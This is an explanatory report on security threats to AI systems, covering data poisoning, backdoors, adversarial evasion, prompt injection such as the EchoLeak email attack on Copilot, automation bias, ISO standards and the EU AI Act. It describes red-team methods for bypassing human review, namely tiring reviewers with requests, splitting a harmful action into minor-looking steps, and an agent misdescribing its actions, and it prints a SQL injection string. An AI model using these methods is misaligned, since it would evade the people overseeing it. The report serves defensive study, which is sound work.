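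Suppose the bank expects two poisoning campaigns a year, each costing €200,000. If waiting 60 days before training the detector on new payments halves the expected loss of €400,000, the bank saves €200,000 a year. But the detector also learns about new kinds of fraud up to 60 days late. If this delay lets through more than €200,000 of other fraud a year, the bank loses money overall. Clause 7 of 27090 is relevant because a defence against poisoning can make evasion easier.

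If poisoning happens anyway, 42001 requires corrective action, which it defines as eliminating the cause and preventing a recurrence. Deleting the mislabeled transfers would repair the current training set, but the bank would also have to change how it assigns labels.

The references between the standards are incomplete, so an organization that follows only those in the older documents could miss the more detailed guidance on poisoning in ISO 27090. ISO 42001 refers readers to ISO 23894 for help with risk management. According to OWASP's *General controls*, ISO 23894 refers them to ISO 24028 for security threats. ISO 24028 is a short survey from 2020 that OWASP considers less comprehensive than newer catalogues. ISO 27090 draws on ISO 42001, but both ISO 42001 and ISO 23894 came out years before ISO 27090 was finished.

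For overreliance, the bank can complete the first step and much of the third, but it has no equivalent of 27090 to consult. It would have to find its own evidence on how analysts respond to wrong scores and decide which remedies to try.

### What a certificate shows about poisoning and evasion

A 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found an organization's AI management system to conform to the standard. *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification*, by DNV, which issues such certificates, explains that the organization must first put an effective system in place. The certificate is useful evidence that the organization has assigned responsibility for AI risks and has a process for dealing with them. Without such a process, a company may not know which of its models learn from data that outsiders can influence.

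An ISO 42001 certificate does not show that a model resists attack, because the standard sets no maximum attack success rate and lets each organization choose its own risk criteria. Yacini (2026), writing in *ISO 42001* for a company that went through certification, says that the standard does not certify a model as accurate or unbiased. In Carminati and colleagues' simulation, at least 60% of disguised transfers passed every detector they tested. A bank with a detector that weak could still obtain a certificate if it had assessed the risk properly and judged it acceptable.

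The certificate may not cover the system a customer cares about. An organization sets the boundaries of its own management system, so the bank could certify one that covers its customer chatbot but not its fraud detector. It may also exclude controls in the standard's annex if it justifies the decision. Aguardic, which sells AI governance software, says some auditors accept written procedures that staff follow in practice, even if no technical controls enforce them. A vendor's account is weak evidence of how common this is.

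Even a control within the certificate's scope may fail. ISO/IEC 42001 notes that controls "may not always exert the intended or assumed modifying effect". For example, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke defences whose designers had tested them and reported that they worked. An auditor who didn't know to ask for an adaptive attack would probably have accepted those tests.

Evidence about a particular model has to come from tests of that model. AIQI's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ) about ISO/IEC 42001* similarly distinguishes the standard, which concerns an organization's practices, from the EU AI Act, which concerns individual systems. For high-risk systems, CEN-CENELEC's European draft *prEN 18282* includes technical measures against data poisoning and model evasion.

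A customer who receives a 42001 certificate should therefore check its scope and ask for the statement of applicability to see which controls the supplier left out and why. For a fraud detector, the customer should also ask how often adaptive attacks succeeded against the current version and how the supplier decides which new payments to train on.

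## How the EU AI Act turns the three threats into legal duties

The EU AI Act, a binding law that entered into force on 1 August 2024, covers all three threats. Article 15 deals with data poisoning and evasion, and Article 14 deals with automation bias. NIST and ISO cover attacks and overreliance in separate documents, which most organizations are not required to follow.

Both articles apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement. It can also be high-risk if it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that is regulated by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Annex III includes credit scoring, such as a model that decides who gets a loan, but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The bank's fraud detector would therefore normally fall outside both articles.

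The Act divides the duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. A company that builds a system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

### Article 15: resisting attacks

Article 15 makes the provider responsible for a system's security. According to the European Commission's *Article 15*, part of its online edition of the Act, a high-risk system must withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. Paragraph 5 lists the weaknesses specific to AI that the provider's measures must address where appropriate:

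- **Data poisoning**, such as the 250 documents that planted a backdoor.
- **Model poisoning**, or manipulation of pre-trained components, as by the dishonest supplier in *BadNets*.
- **Adversarial examples or model evasion**, such as the stickers on the stop sign.
- **Confidentiality attacks**, such as extracting training data.
- **Model flaws**, which the article does not define.

Prompt injection is not on the list, but the general duty probably covers it, since an outsider who hides instructions in an email is trying to change the system's outputs. It is less clear whether the duty covers insiders, because an employee who flips labels may not count as a third party.

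Paragraph 4 covers accidental errors and requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to faults. Nolte et al. explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that machine-learning researchers often study accidental and deliberate disruptions together. The Act separates them, so a wrong label could fall under paragraph 4 or paragraph 5, depending on whether someone inserted it deliberately.

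The article requires an "appropriate" level of security but sets no maximum attack success rate, and it does not say how much a provider should assume an attacker knows about the system. A fixed limit would be hard to write because even the best-defended classifier on CIFAR-10 gets about a quarter of attacked images wrong, so a strict limit could rule out image classifiers altogether. But the flexible wording lets a provider test against a weak attack and call the result appropriate, although a regulator could later disagree.

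### Article 14: staying aware of automation bias

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty also includes enabling them to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output, which the Act calls automation bias (paragraph 4(b)).

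The provider can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

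Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. In Skitka's cockpit research, two-person crews made as many errors as individuals, but those crews worked together. Separate checks may work better if the second person does not know the first person's answer.

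### Why awareness is harder to test than security

A regulator can test a provider's security measures by attacking the system and measuring, for example, the share of altered inputs that get through. Another team can repeat the test. A bad result shows that the system is not secure, but a stronger attack may still succeed against a system that does well.

Users who are aware that an AI system can make mistakes may still fail to catch them. The students in Skitka's experiment knew that their aid could fail and still followed most of its wrong instructions. A provider could show a warning on the screen and use a quiz to confirm that users remember it, but it still wouldn't know whether they catch errors.

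Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, make the main legal criticism of paragraph 4(b). They argue that the Act divides responsibility unevenly and that the division does not match the causes of automation bias. The provider must make awareness possible, but the deployer controls many of the conditions that lead to overreliance, such as workload and time pressure. They also question whether the law should require only awareness instead of regulating the risk itself. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and they found nothing in its drafting history to explain why.

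The Act partly answers this criticism. Article 26 gives the deployer its own duties, including providing overseers with the "necessary support", which arguably includes enough time. Article 14 also requires *effective* oversight, so a regulator could decide that a warning is not enough. But neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers accept wrong outputs.

Another criticism is that mandatory oversight creates false confidence. "Too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea," the economist Johannes Walter said in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Article 14, however, presents oversight as a way to reduce the risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and security. Oversight also makes a particular person responsible for checking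 the system, which can be useful even if that person misses some errors. But a company could also blame an employee for failures that nobody could realistically have caught.

Laux and Ruschemeier propose that technical standards draw on research into automation bias. A draft European standard on human oversight now has a clause on testing for automation bias.

### The new dates and who escapes them

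Articles 14 and 15 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days before that date and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The lawmakers gave late standards and the slow appointment of national authorities as reasons for the delay.

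The Omnibus did not change the wording of either article, but some of its other changes affect them:

- **Older systems.** A system already on the market when the rules start to apply is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The provider may even keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Security.** A system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements. That rule already existed in the other law, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act.
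- **Training.** Providers and deployers used to have to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough. They now have to support the development of that knowledge, without guaranteeing any particular level. Overseers of high-risk systems must still have the "necessary" training under Article 26.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act too demanding on high-risk systems and argues that the Omnibus mostly postponed this problem without fixing it. The extra time could be useful for Article 14 if it leads to a workable test for overreliance.

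### Standards that would give a presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard written at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a reference to the standard, authorities presume that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not give this presumption. Providers may comply without following a harmonised standard, but they must then show that their measures are appropriate.

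The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the standards in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only the standard on providers' quality management had come out by then, and the rest were still in development.

| | Cybersecurity | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | prEN 18282 | prEN 18229-3 |
| Related article | 15(5) | 14 |
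| End of public comment in Germany | 15 July 2026 | 7 October 2026 |
| Tests listed in the contents | Poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality, red-teaming | Automation bias |

The cybersecurity draft, CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each kind of attack listed in Article 15(5). It also covers threats to generative AI. The Act leaves open what testers should assume an attacker knows and when a result is acceptable, and the draft has sections on both. Its definition of data poisoning is wider than the usual one because it includes data that a model retrieves while in use, so it could cover the EchoLeak email.

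The draft states that no measures can remove all risk. If a particular technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in its documentation. This allows providers to adopt new defences, but they could also give weak reasons for avoiding a technique.

The human oversight draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), separates "awareness of automation bias" from "testing for automation bias". It also has a section on overload, a cause of overreliance that a warning cannot fix. Article 14 would be much easier to enforce if a standard required providers to measure how often people accept wrong outputs. In the meantime, Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a guide to Article 14.

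To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the public consultation goes well. Comments from that consultation are then left for the next version, so the first edition could come out with known weaknesses. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

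Separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. For the most capable models, which the Act describes as having "systemic risk", Article 55 requires the provider to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. Unlike Article 15, it does not list poisoning or evasion. According to the European Parliament's timeline, the Commission had not requested standards for these models by October 2026. The Commission recommends a code of practice instead, but following it does not give a presumption of conformity. In November 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

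### A hiring tool under both articles

Suppose a supplier sells an employer a tool that scores job applications and learns from past hiring decisions, like the one in NIST's recruitment example. Under the Act, the supplier is the provider and the employer is the deployer. The employer receives 1,000 applications, and the tool recommends 200. Recruitment is an Annex III use, so both articles would apply to a new tool of this kind from December 2027.

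Under Article 15, the supplier would need to deal with at least three problems:

1. **Evasion.** To catch hidden keywords, the supplier could compare the text its software extracts with what a person sees on the page. It should then ask testers who know about this check to get weak applications recommended anyway, and record how often they succeed.
2. **Poisoning.** To keep fake applications from influencing the next update, the supplier could limit how much any one source contributes and test each new version on a trusted set before release.
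3. **Feedback loops.** If the tool learns only from applicants it recommended, it never finds out which rejected applicants would have done well. Article 15(4) requires providers to reduce the risk that biased outputs shape what a system learns next. The employer could help by interviewing a few low-scoring applicants chosen at random.

Under Article 14, the supplier could show which parts of an application affected the score, make the score easy to override, and warn recruiters about automation bias. It could also tell the employer to have recruiters judge some applications before they see the scores.

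The employer would have to choose recruiters with the skill, authority and time to disagree with the tool's output. IAPP notes that companies often point to an organizational chart and assume that meets the requirement. The employer would also have to tell applicants that it is using the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

The power to override a score doesn't help the 800 rejected applicants if nobody reads their applications. Suppose recruiters read 100 of those applications, chosen at random, and find four qualified people. The best estimate is then that 32 of the 800 are qualified, although the true number could plausibly be between about 15 and 75.

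This check measures only the tool's mistakes. To measure how much the recruiters rely on the tool, the employer could mix in 40 applications with deliberately wrong scores. If the recruiters accept 30 of those scores, their oversight catches only about a quarter of such errors. The Act does not say whether a quarter is enough, but the employer would know it needs another safeguard.

The tool's supplier assesses its own compliance, because among the Annex III uses only biometric systems can require independent assessment. A regulator may not look at the evidence until something goes wrong.

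If the supplier first sells the tool before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change its design, private employers could keep using it without complying with either article. It is less clear whether retraining the tool on new hiring decisions would count as a significant change.

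## What the cases share and how they compare with conventional security threats

Most of the seven attacks and experiments have a rough counterpart among three threats that security teams faced long before companies used machine learning: supply-chain attacks, input injection and social engineering. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker corrupts something the victim gets from someone else, such as a software package. In input injection, a program mishandles hostile input, typically by running part of it as a command. Social engineering means deceiving a person into doing what the attacker wants.

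| Case | Stage | Access needed | Property harmed | Attacker required? | Nearest conventional counterpart | Did a fix remove the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned spam filter | Training | Sending the victim email | Availability | Yes | Input injection | Partly: one defence caught dictionary attacks but few focused ones |
| Backdoor from 250 documents | Training, then test | Getting text into the training data | Integrity | Yes | Supply-chain attack | Partly: further training helps if the developer knows the planted behaviour |
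| Altered images | Test | The model's parameters, or a similar model | Integrity | Yes | Input injection | No: the best CIFAR-10 model still gets about 26% of attacked images wrong |
| Cylance bypass | Test | A copy of the product | Integrity | Yes | Input injection | Partly: the bypass still worked on the home edition seven weeks later |
| EchoLeak | Test | An employee's email address | Confidentiality | Yes | Input injection | For one route: three similar leaks followed in 2026 |
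| Doctors following wrong advice | Test | None | Correctness of a decision | No | Social engineering, without a deceiver | No: a confidence display reduced the errors |
| Invented software packages | Test | A free registry account | Integrity of the programmer's computer | Yes, for serious harm | Supply-chain attack | Partly: registries can block some names, but models still invent others |

Some of these threats resemble conventional attacks more closely than others. If an attacker publishes ordinary malware under a package name that a model invented, a programmer who installs it is compromised as in any other supply-chain attack. Altered images are only loosely like input injection, because no command runs and the classifier outputs a label, as it does for every image.

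### Flaws in learned behaviour

In conventional software, a vulnerability is usually a mistake in rules that a programmer wrote, and another programmer can find and correct it. Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid (2025), in *Threat Modeling for AI*, point out that a learning algorithm infers its rules from data, so developers can change them only indirectly, for example by changing the data or the training process. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no mistake in the code, because the attacker supplied words to a filter that counted them exactly as its programmers intended.

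Repairing a model may mean retraining it, which can change behaviour unrelated to the flaw. When researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek Coder to invent fewer package names, its score on a programming test fell by half. A developer who corrects a line of conventional code can usually better predict what else the change will affect. If a model has been poisoned, the developer also has to find and remove the poisoned data before retraining, or the flaw will come back.

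Not every repair needs retraining. Microsoft closed EchoLeak's route on its own servers, but Copilot's model still could not reliably separate instructions from data.

### Prompt injection and SQL injection

SQL injection is a useful comparison because programmers know how to prevent it completely. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into this command:

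`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 'Smith'`

A visitor who types `x' OR '1'='1` instead of "Smith" turns the command into a request for every order, since 1 always equals 1. To prevent this, the programmer uses a parameterised query, which sends the database the command with a blank in it and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then searches for a customer named `x' OR '1'='1` and finds nobody. No other wording will work either, because the database never treats the visitor's text as part of the command.

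The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025 against expecting a similar remedy for prompt injection. David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explained in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, with no separate channel for data. Marking some of the text as untrusted, or training the model to ignore instructions in it, makes an attack harder but does not guarantee that the model won't follow those instructions.

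David C prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using its greater authority on the attacker's behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises organizations to limit the damage instead. He recommends a rule, taken from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the person whose text it reads. Under this rule, EchoLeak would have failed, because Copilot would have lost access to the company's files as soon as it read the outsider's email.

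Not everyone classifies the flaw his way. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, lists its entry for prompt injection as a type of command injection. According to its guidance, however, indirect injection may need a different entry, so the catalogue does not settle how to classify EchoLeak.

The comparison with SQL injection is still useful for designing the software around a model. Splitting the work between a privileged and a quarantined model keeps an outsider's text away from the model that chooses the actions, much as a parameterised query keeps a visitor's text out of the command. But the comparison misleads developers who conclude that a filter or a marker inside the prompt gives the same protection.

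According to David C, people first described SQL injection in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had come to depend on databases without protecting them. He expects a similar wave of breaches if companies build language models into most of their software before they limit what the models can do, and this time there may be no complete remedy.

### Permitted inputs and partial success

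People who attack an AI system often do nothing that the system forbids. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), a catalogue by researchers at Microsoft and Harvard, classifies seven of 11 attacks, including poisoning and altered inputs, as breaking none of the usual technical rules on access. The people who corrupted the chatbot Tay, for example, needed only Twitter accounts. The four attacks that do break the rules involve a dishonest supplier, a model that someone tampers with during download, or an ordinary software bug.

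Conventional attackers can also start with permitted inputs, such as text typed into a shop's search box or a phishing email sent to an employee. But SQL injection through the search box makes the shop's database run a command the visitor had no right to give, and a monitoring system can look for such commands. An evaded classifier only gives a wrong label, so a monitoring system has no forbidden command to find.

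Attacks on AI systems also succeed only partially more often than conventional attacks do. Skylight's text got most malicious files past Cylance, but not all. Many conventional attacks work every time on a vulnerable version of the software and never on a corrected one, though some fail at random, such as those that depend on exact timing.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. A defence that cuts the success rate from 50% to 5% therefore raises the average from 2 attempts to 20. The extra attempts hardly matter to someone who can test malware on a private copy of the product, but they matter much more to someone who has to put new stickers on a road sign each time, where people might notice.

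### The case for continuity

Despite these differences, security teams can still use established methods. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues at Intel recommend asset-centred threat modelling, in which defenders list what they need to protect and work out what an attacker could do to each item. For AI, the list has eight kinds of asset: inputs, outputs, explanations of outputs, datasets, model parameters, training settings, the criteria for validating or monitoring the model, and the results of those checks.

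The method keeps confidentiality, integrity and availability but divides the first two more finely. For confidentiality, an attacker might read a whole asset, read part of it, infer something about it, or only observe how often the system uses it. An attacker with power over one asset usually has a weaker power over whatever depends on it. The EchoLeak attacker could write anything in the email, which let them add to Copilot's input and, through it, influence the output. Similarly, the bank's fraudster can add transfers to the training data and so influence the next model.

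Defenders can reuse this analysis when a new attack appears, instead of examining the whole product again. They can also include conventional flaws in it, such as a bug that lets an intruder alter a model's inputs. But none of the eight assets is a person, so the method has to be extended to cover an analyst who defers to a score.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organization, has extended a conventional tool in a similar way. Its ATT&CK catalogue describes how attackers operate against computer networks. According to MITRE (2023), its catalogue of attacks on AI, ATLAS, is modeled on ATT&CK, and the techniques in the two are complementary. ATLAS grew out of a list that MITRE, Microsoft and 11 other organizations drew up in 2020, according to Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025).

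Both catalogues group techniques under tactics, which are an attacker's intermediate goals, such as getting into a system or stealing data. In the July 2026 edition of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 of the 16 tactics have a counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, for example by training a stand-in model or making adversarial examples.

The count overstates how similar the two kinds of attack are, because attackers can pursue the same goal by different methods. Both ATT&CK and ATLAS include "persistence" (keeping a foothold in a system), for example, but in ATLAS an attacker can achieve it by leaving poisoned training data behind. CyberDefenders' glossary entry *MITRE ATLAS*, which counts about 101 techniques in the May 2026 edition, notes that ATT&CK does not cover poisoned training sets or adversarial examples.

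Conventional attacks on AI systems are also common enough to deserve separate attention. Smith and Ingram describe more than 100 malicious models found in early 2024 on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Loading one could run the attacker's code. Familiar measures such as digital signatures and isolated test environments help against such files. But they would not reveal a backdoor that a trustworthy supplier's model had picked up from poisoned web pages, since the supplier would sign the model in good faith.

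### What practitioners report

*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 139 people who work with machine learning. Some reported evasion or poisoning, but respondents appeared to worry more about conventional threats, such as botnets and weak access control. Their worry is a poor measure of danger, however, because only 28.7% reported knowing about attacks on machine learning, and those who did tended to be more concerned.

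The later survey of 271 practitioners by Grosse and colleagues puts figures on the gap between the access that researchers assume and the access that outsiders have:

- **Training data.** Of 16 poisoning studies, 13 let the attacker alter 10% to 30% of the data. At most about 11% of respondents took that share of their data from public sources.
- **Queries.** Of 11 studies of evasion without access to the model, eight needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of respondents set a limit in that range. Most allowed none, fewer than 100, or an unlimited number.
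- **The model itself.** Outsiders had the access that a gradient attack requires in 4.1% of cases. Without the need to see inside the model, the figure rose to 34.6%.

These results suggest that ordinary access control already prevents many published attacks, which supports the case for continuity. But having only a small share of public data in a training set is weak protection against a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. In addition, 48.1% of respondents fine-tuned models from other organizations, and they probably could not inspect the data used to train those models.

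The survey ran from April to July 2023 and excluded people who worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. It therefore provides little evidence about office assistants like Copilot, which take input from anyone who can email an employee.

### Do CVE entries and severity scores fit?

The CVE list gives publicly known software flaws an identifier. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), these identifiers let organizations be confident they are discussing the same vulnerability. The system suited EchoLeak, which affected one product that one company was responsible for fixing.

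The CVE list is less suited to general weaknesses in models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that problems such as hostile prompts and poisoned training data look like vulnerabilities but do not meet the list's definition. NVIDIA publishes models, so it has an interest in keeping them off the list. But listing such weaknesses would be difficult in practice. Nearly every image classifier is open to adversarial examples, so one entry would have to cover thousands of models, and no update would resolve it.

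The CVE programme's AI working group took a similar view, according to the CVE Board's minutes, and emphasized that most problems arise in applications that use models, not in the models themselves. The group's draft guide covers prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) analysed entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was still unclear whether the programme could record AI flaws adequately.

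There is also a case for giving models CVE identifiers. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) used thought experiments to explore what would happen if machine-learning flaws had these identifiers. They expected the identifiers to introduce machine-learning researchers to how security teams handle flaws in working systems. An identifier would be most useful for a particular poisoned model, because everyone who had downloaded it would need to know which file to delete.

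Severity scores like EchoLeak's do not include a success rate. Skylight and Cylance measured success rates of 88.54% and 50% for the same bypass, and the same score could apply to both. It could also apply to a partly repaired product that the bypass still defeated 10% of the time. A more informative record would add the attack success rate, the number of attempts allowed, and whether the testers adapted the attack to the defence.

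Companies can still rate AI flaws alongside conventional ones. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe a Microsoft scale that uses the same kinds of rating for both, such as "critical" and "important". Such a scale helps a security team decide what to fix first, even if it cannot show how often an attack works.

### Should overreliance count as a security threat?

Siva Kumar and colleagues divide failures into intentional ones, in which an adversary is trying to subvert the system, and unintentional ones, in which the system produces a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome" without an adversary. Their six examples of unintentional failure include incomplete testing and unaltered images that confuse a classifier. All six concern the model or its testing, so the catalogue does not include overreliance.

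Overreliance can occur on either side of this division, because a person can accept an accidental error or one that an attacker caused.

One argument against calling this a security threat is that the word "security" would lose its usual meaning. *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (Chang, Saade and colleagues, 2025) defines AI security as ensuring accountability for AI systems and protecting them from unauthorized use, loss of availability and loss of integrity. It puts reliable and ethical behaviour under AI safety. By these definitions, a radiologist who follows an AI system's accidental error has a safety problem rather than a security problem.

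The number of accidental errors could also overwhelm a security team. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) classifies 36 of 133 incidents reported between May and November 2025 (27%) as unreliable outputs, meaning errors that nobody induced. But an organization that prepares only for attacks would overlook more than a quarter of these incidents. The figure is only a rough guide to overreliance, because it counts the models' errors and not people's failures to catch them.

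Overreliance is arguably a security threat because attackers already exploit it. In conventional security, an attacker with a stolen password can send the owner repeated login approval requests until the owner accepts one. Bryan, Severi and colleagues cite such attacks as a warning for AI agents in *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, a Microsoft report from April 2025. They class the bypassing of human review as a security failure and a model's false statements as a safety failure.

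A year of testing strengthened this view at Microsoft. Its red team, which attacks the company's systems to find weaknesses, reported in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) that bypassing human review was the failure it exploited most consistently. Its methods included tiring people with requests and dividing a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to need review.

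The report gives no success rates. Not every bypass involves overreliance, because in some tests the attack ran from start to finish without any request for approval, so nobody had a chance to catch it. To address both kinds of bypass, Microsoft recommends fixed rules for when an agent must ask, stricter approval for irreversible actions, and monitoring for unusual numbers of requests. It also advises developers to base the description of an action on the actual command, because an agent under an attacker's influence could describe the action misleadingly.

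MITRE's ATLAS now includes several techniques that depend on misplaced trust. One, *Publish Hallucinated Entities*, covers attackers who register a package, website or email address that a model invented. It gives invented packages a clear identifier, which NIST's catalogue lacks. Another, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, covers prompts that make an answer look more trustworthy, for example by changing its citations. The security research group Unit 42 reports that criminals have registered web domains that models invent for real brands. In the cases it detected, Unit 42 had predicted the domains 18 to 51 days before criminals registered them.

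Overreliance should count as a security threat wherever a system depends on a person to stop an attack. The security team should test that person's performance as it would any other safeguard.

### How losses multiply when evasion meets overreliance

Testing the model and the reviewer separately can hide how much they lose together. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 fraudulent transfers a year, worth €10,000 each. A detector scores every transfer, and an analyst then reviews it with the score on the screen. To keep the example simple, the analyst stops every fraud that the detector flags. The yearly loss is then:

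loss = N · v · m · (1 − c)

Here N is the number of frauds and v is the value of each. The detector wrongly scores a share m of them as safe, and the analyst catches a share c of those misses. All the figures below are illustrative:

| | Detector misses 5% | Evasion raises misses to 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Careful analyst catches 80% of misses | €100,000 | €800,000 |
| Overreliant analyst catches 20% of misses | €400,000 | €3,200,000 |

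Evasion alone multiplies the loss by 8 and overreliance alone multiplies it by 4, but together they multiply it by 32. Two teams studying these threats separately would report extra losses of €700,000 for evasion and €300,000 for overreliance. Those figures add up to €1 million, but the extra loss when both threats occur together is €3.1 million.

By the same arithmetic, the bank could halve its worst-case loss either by cutting the detector's misses from 40% to 20% or by getting the analyst to catch 60% of misses instead of 20%. It should choose whichever costs less, but it first needs to measure both the detector's miss rate and the analyst's catch rate.

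The formula uses the same analyst catch rate, c, with or without evasion, but evasion may lower or raise it. A transfer that imitates a customer's usual behaviour may also look normal to a careful analyst, which would lower c and increase the loss. Human review works better when the attack fools only the machine, as stickers on a stop sign do, provided the person looks at the sign and not just at the classifier's label.

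An attacker might also lower c deliberately. MITRE's *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes flooding a system with data that triggers extra alerts and wastes analysts' time. A fraudster could first send hundreds of harmless but suspicious-looking payments, so that the disguised transfers arrive when the analysts are tired and behind schedule.

If the bank then trains its next detector on the analysts' decisions, the missed frauds poison the training data. With a careful analyst and no evasion, 10 frauds a year would be labelled legitimate in that data, compared with 320 if evasion and overreliance were combined. The next detector might then miss even more.
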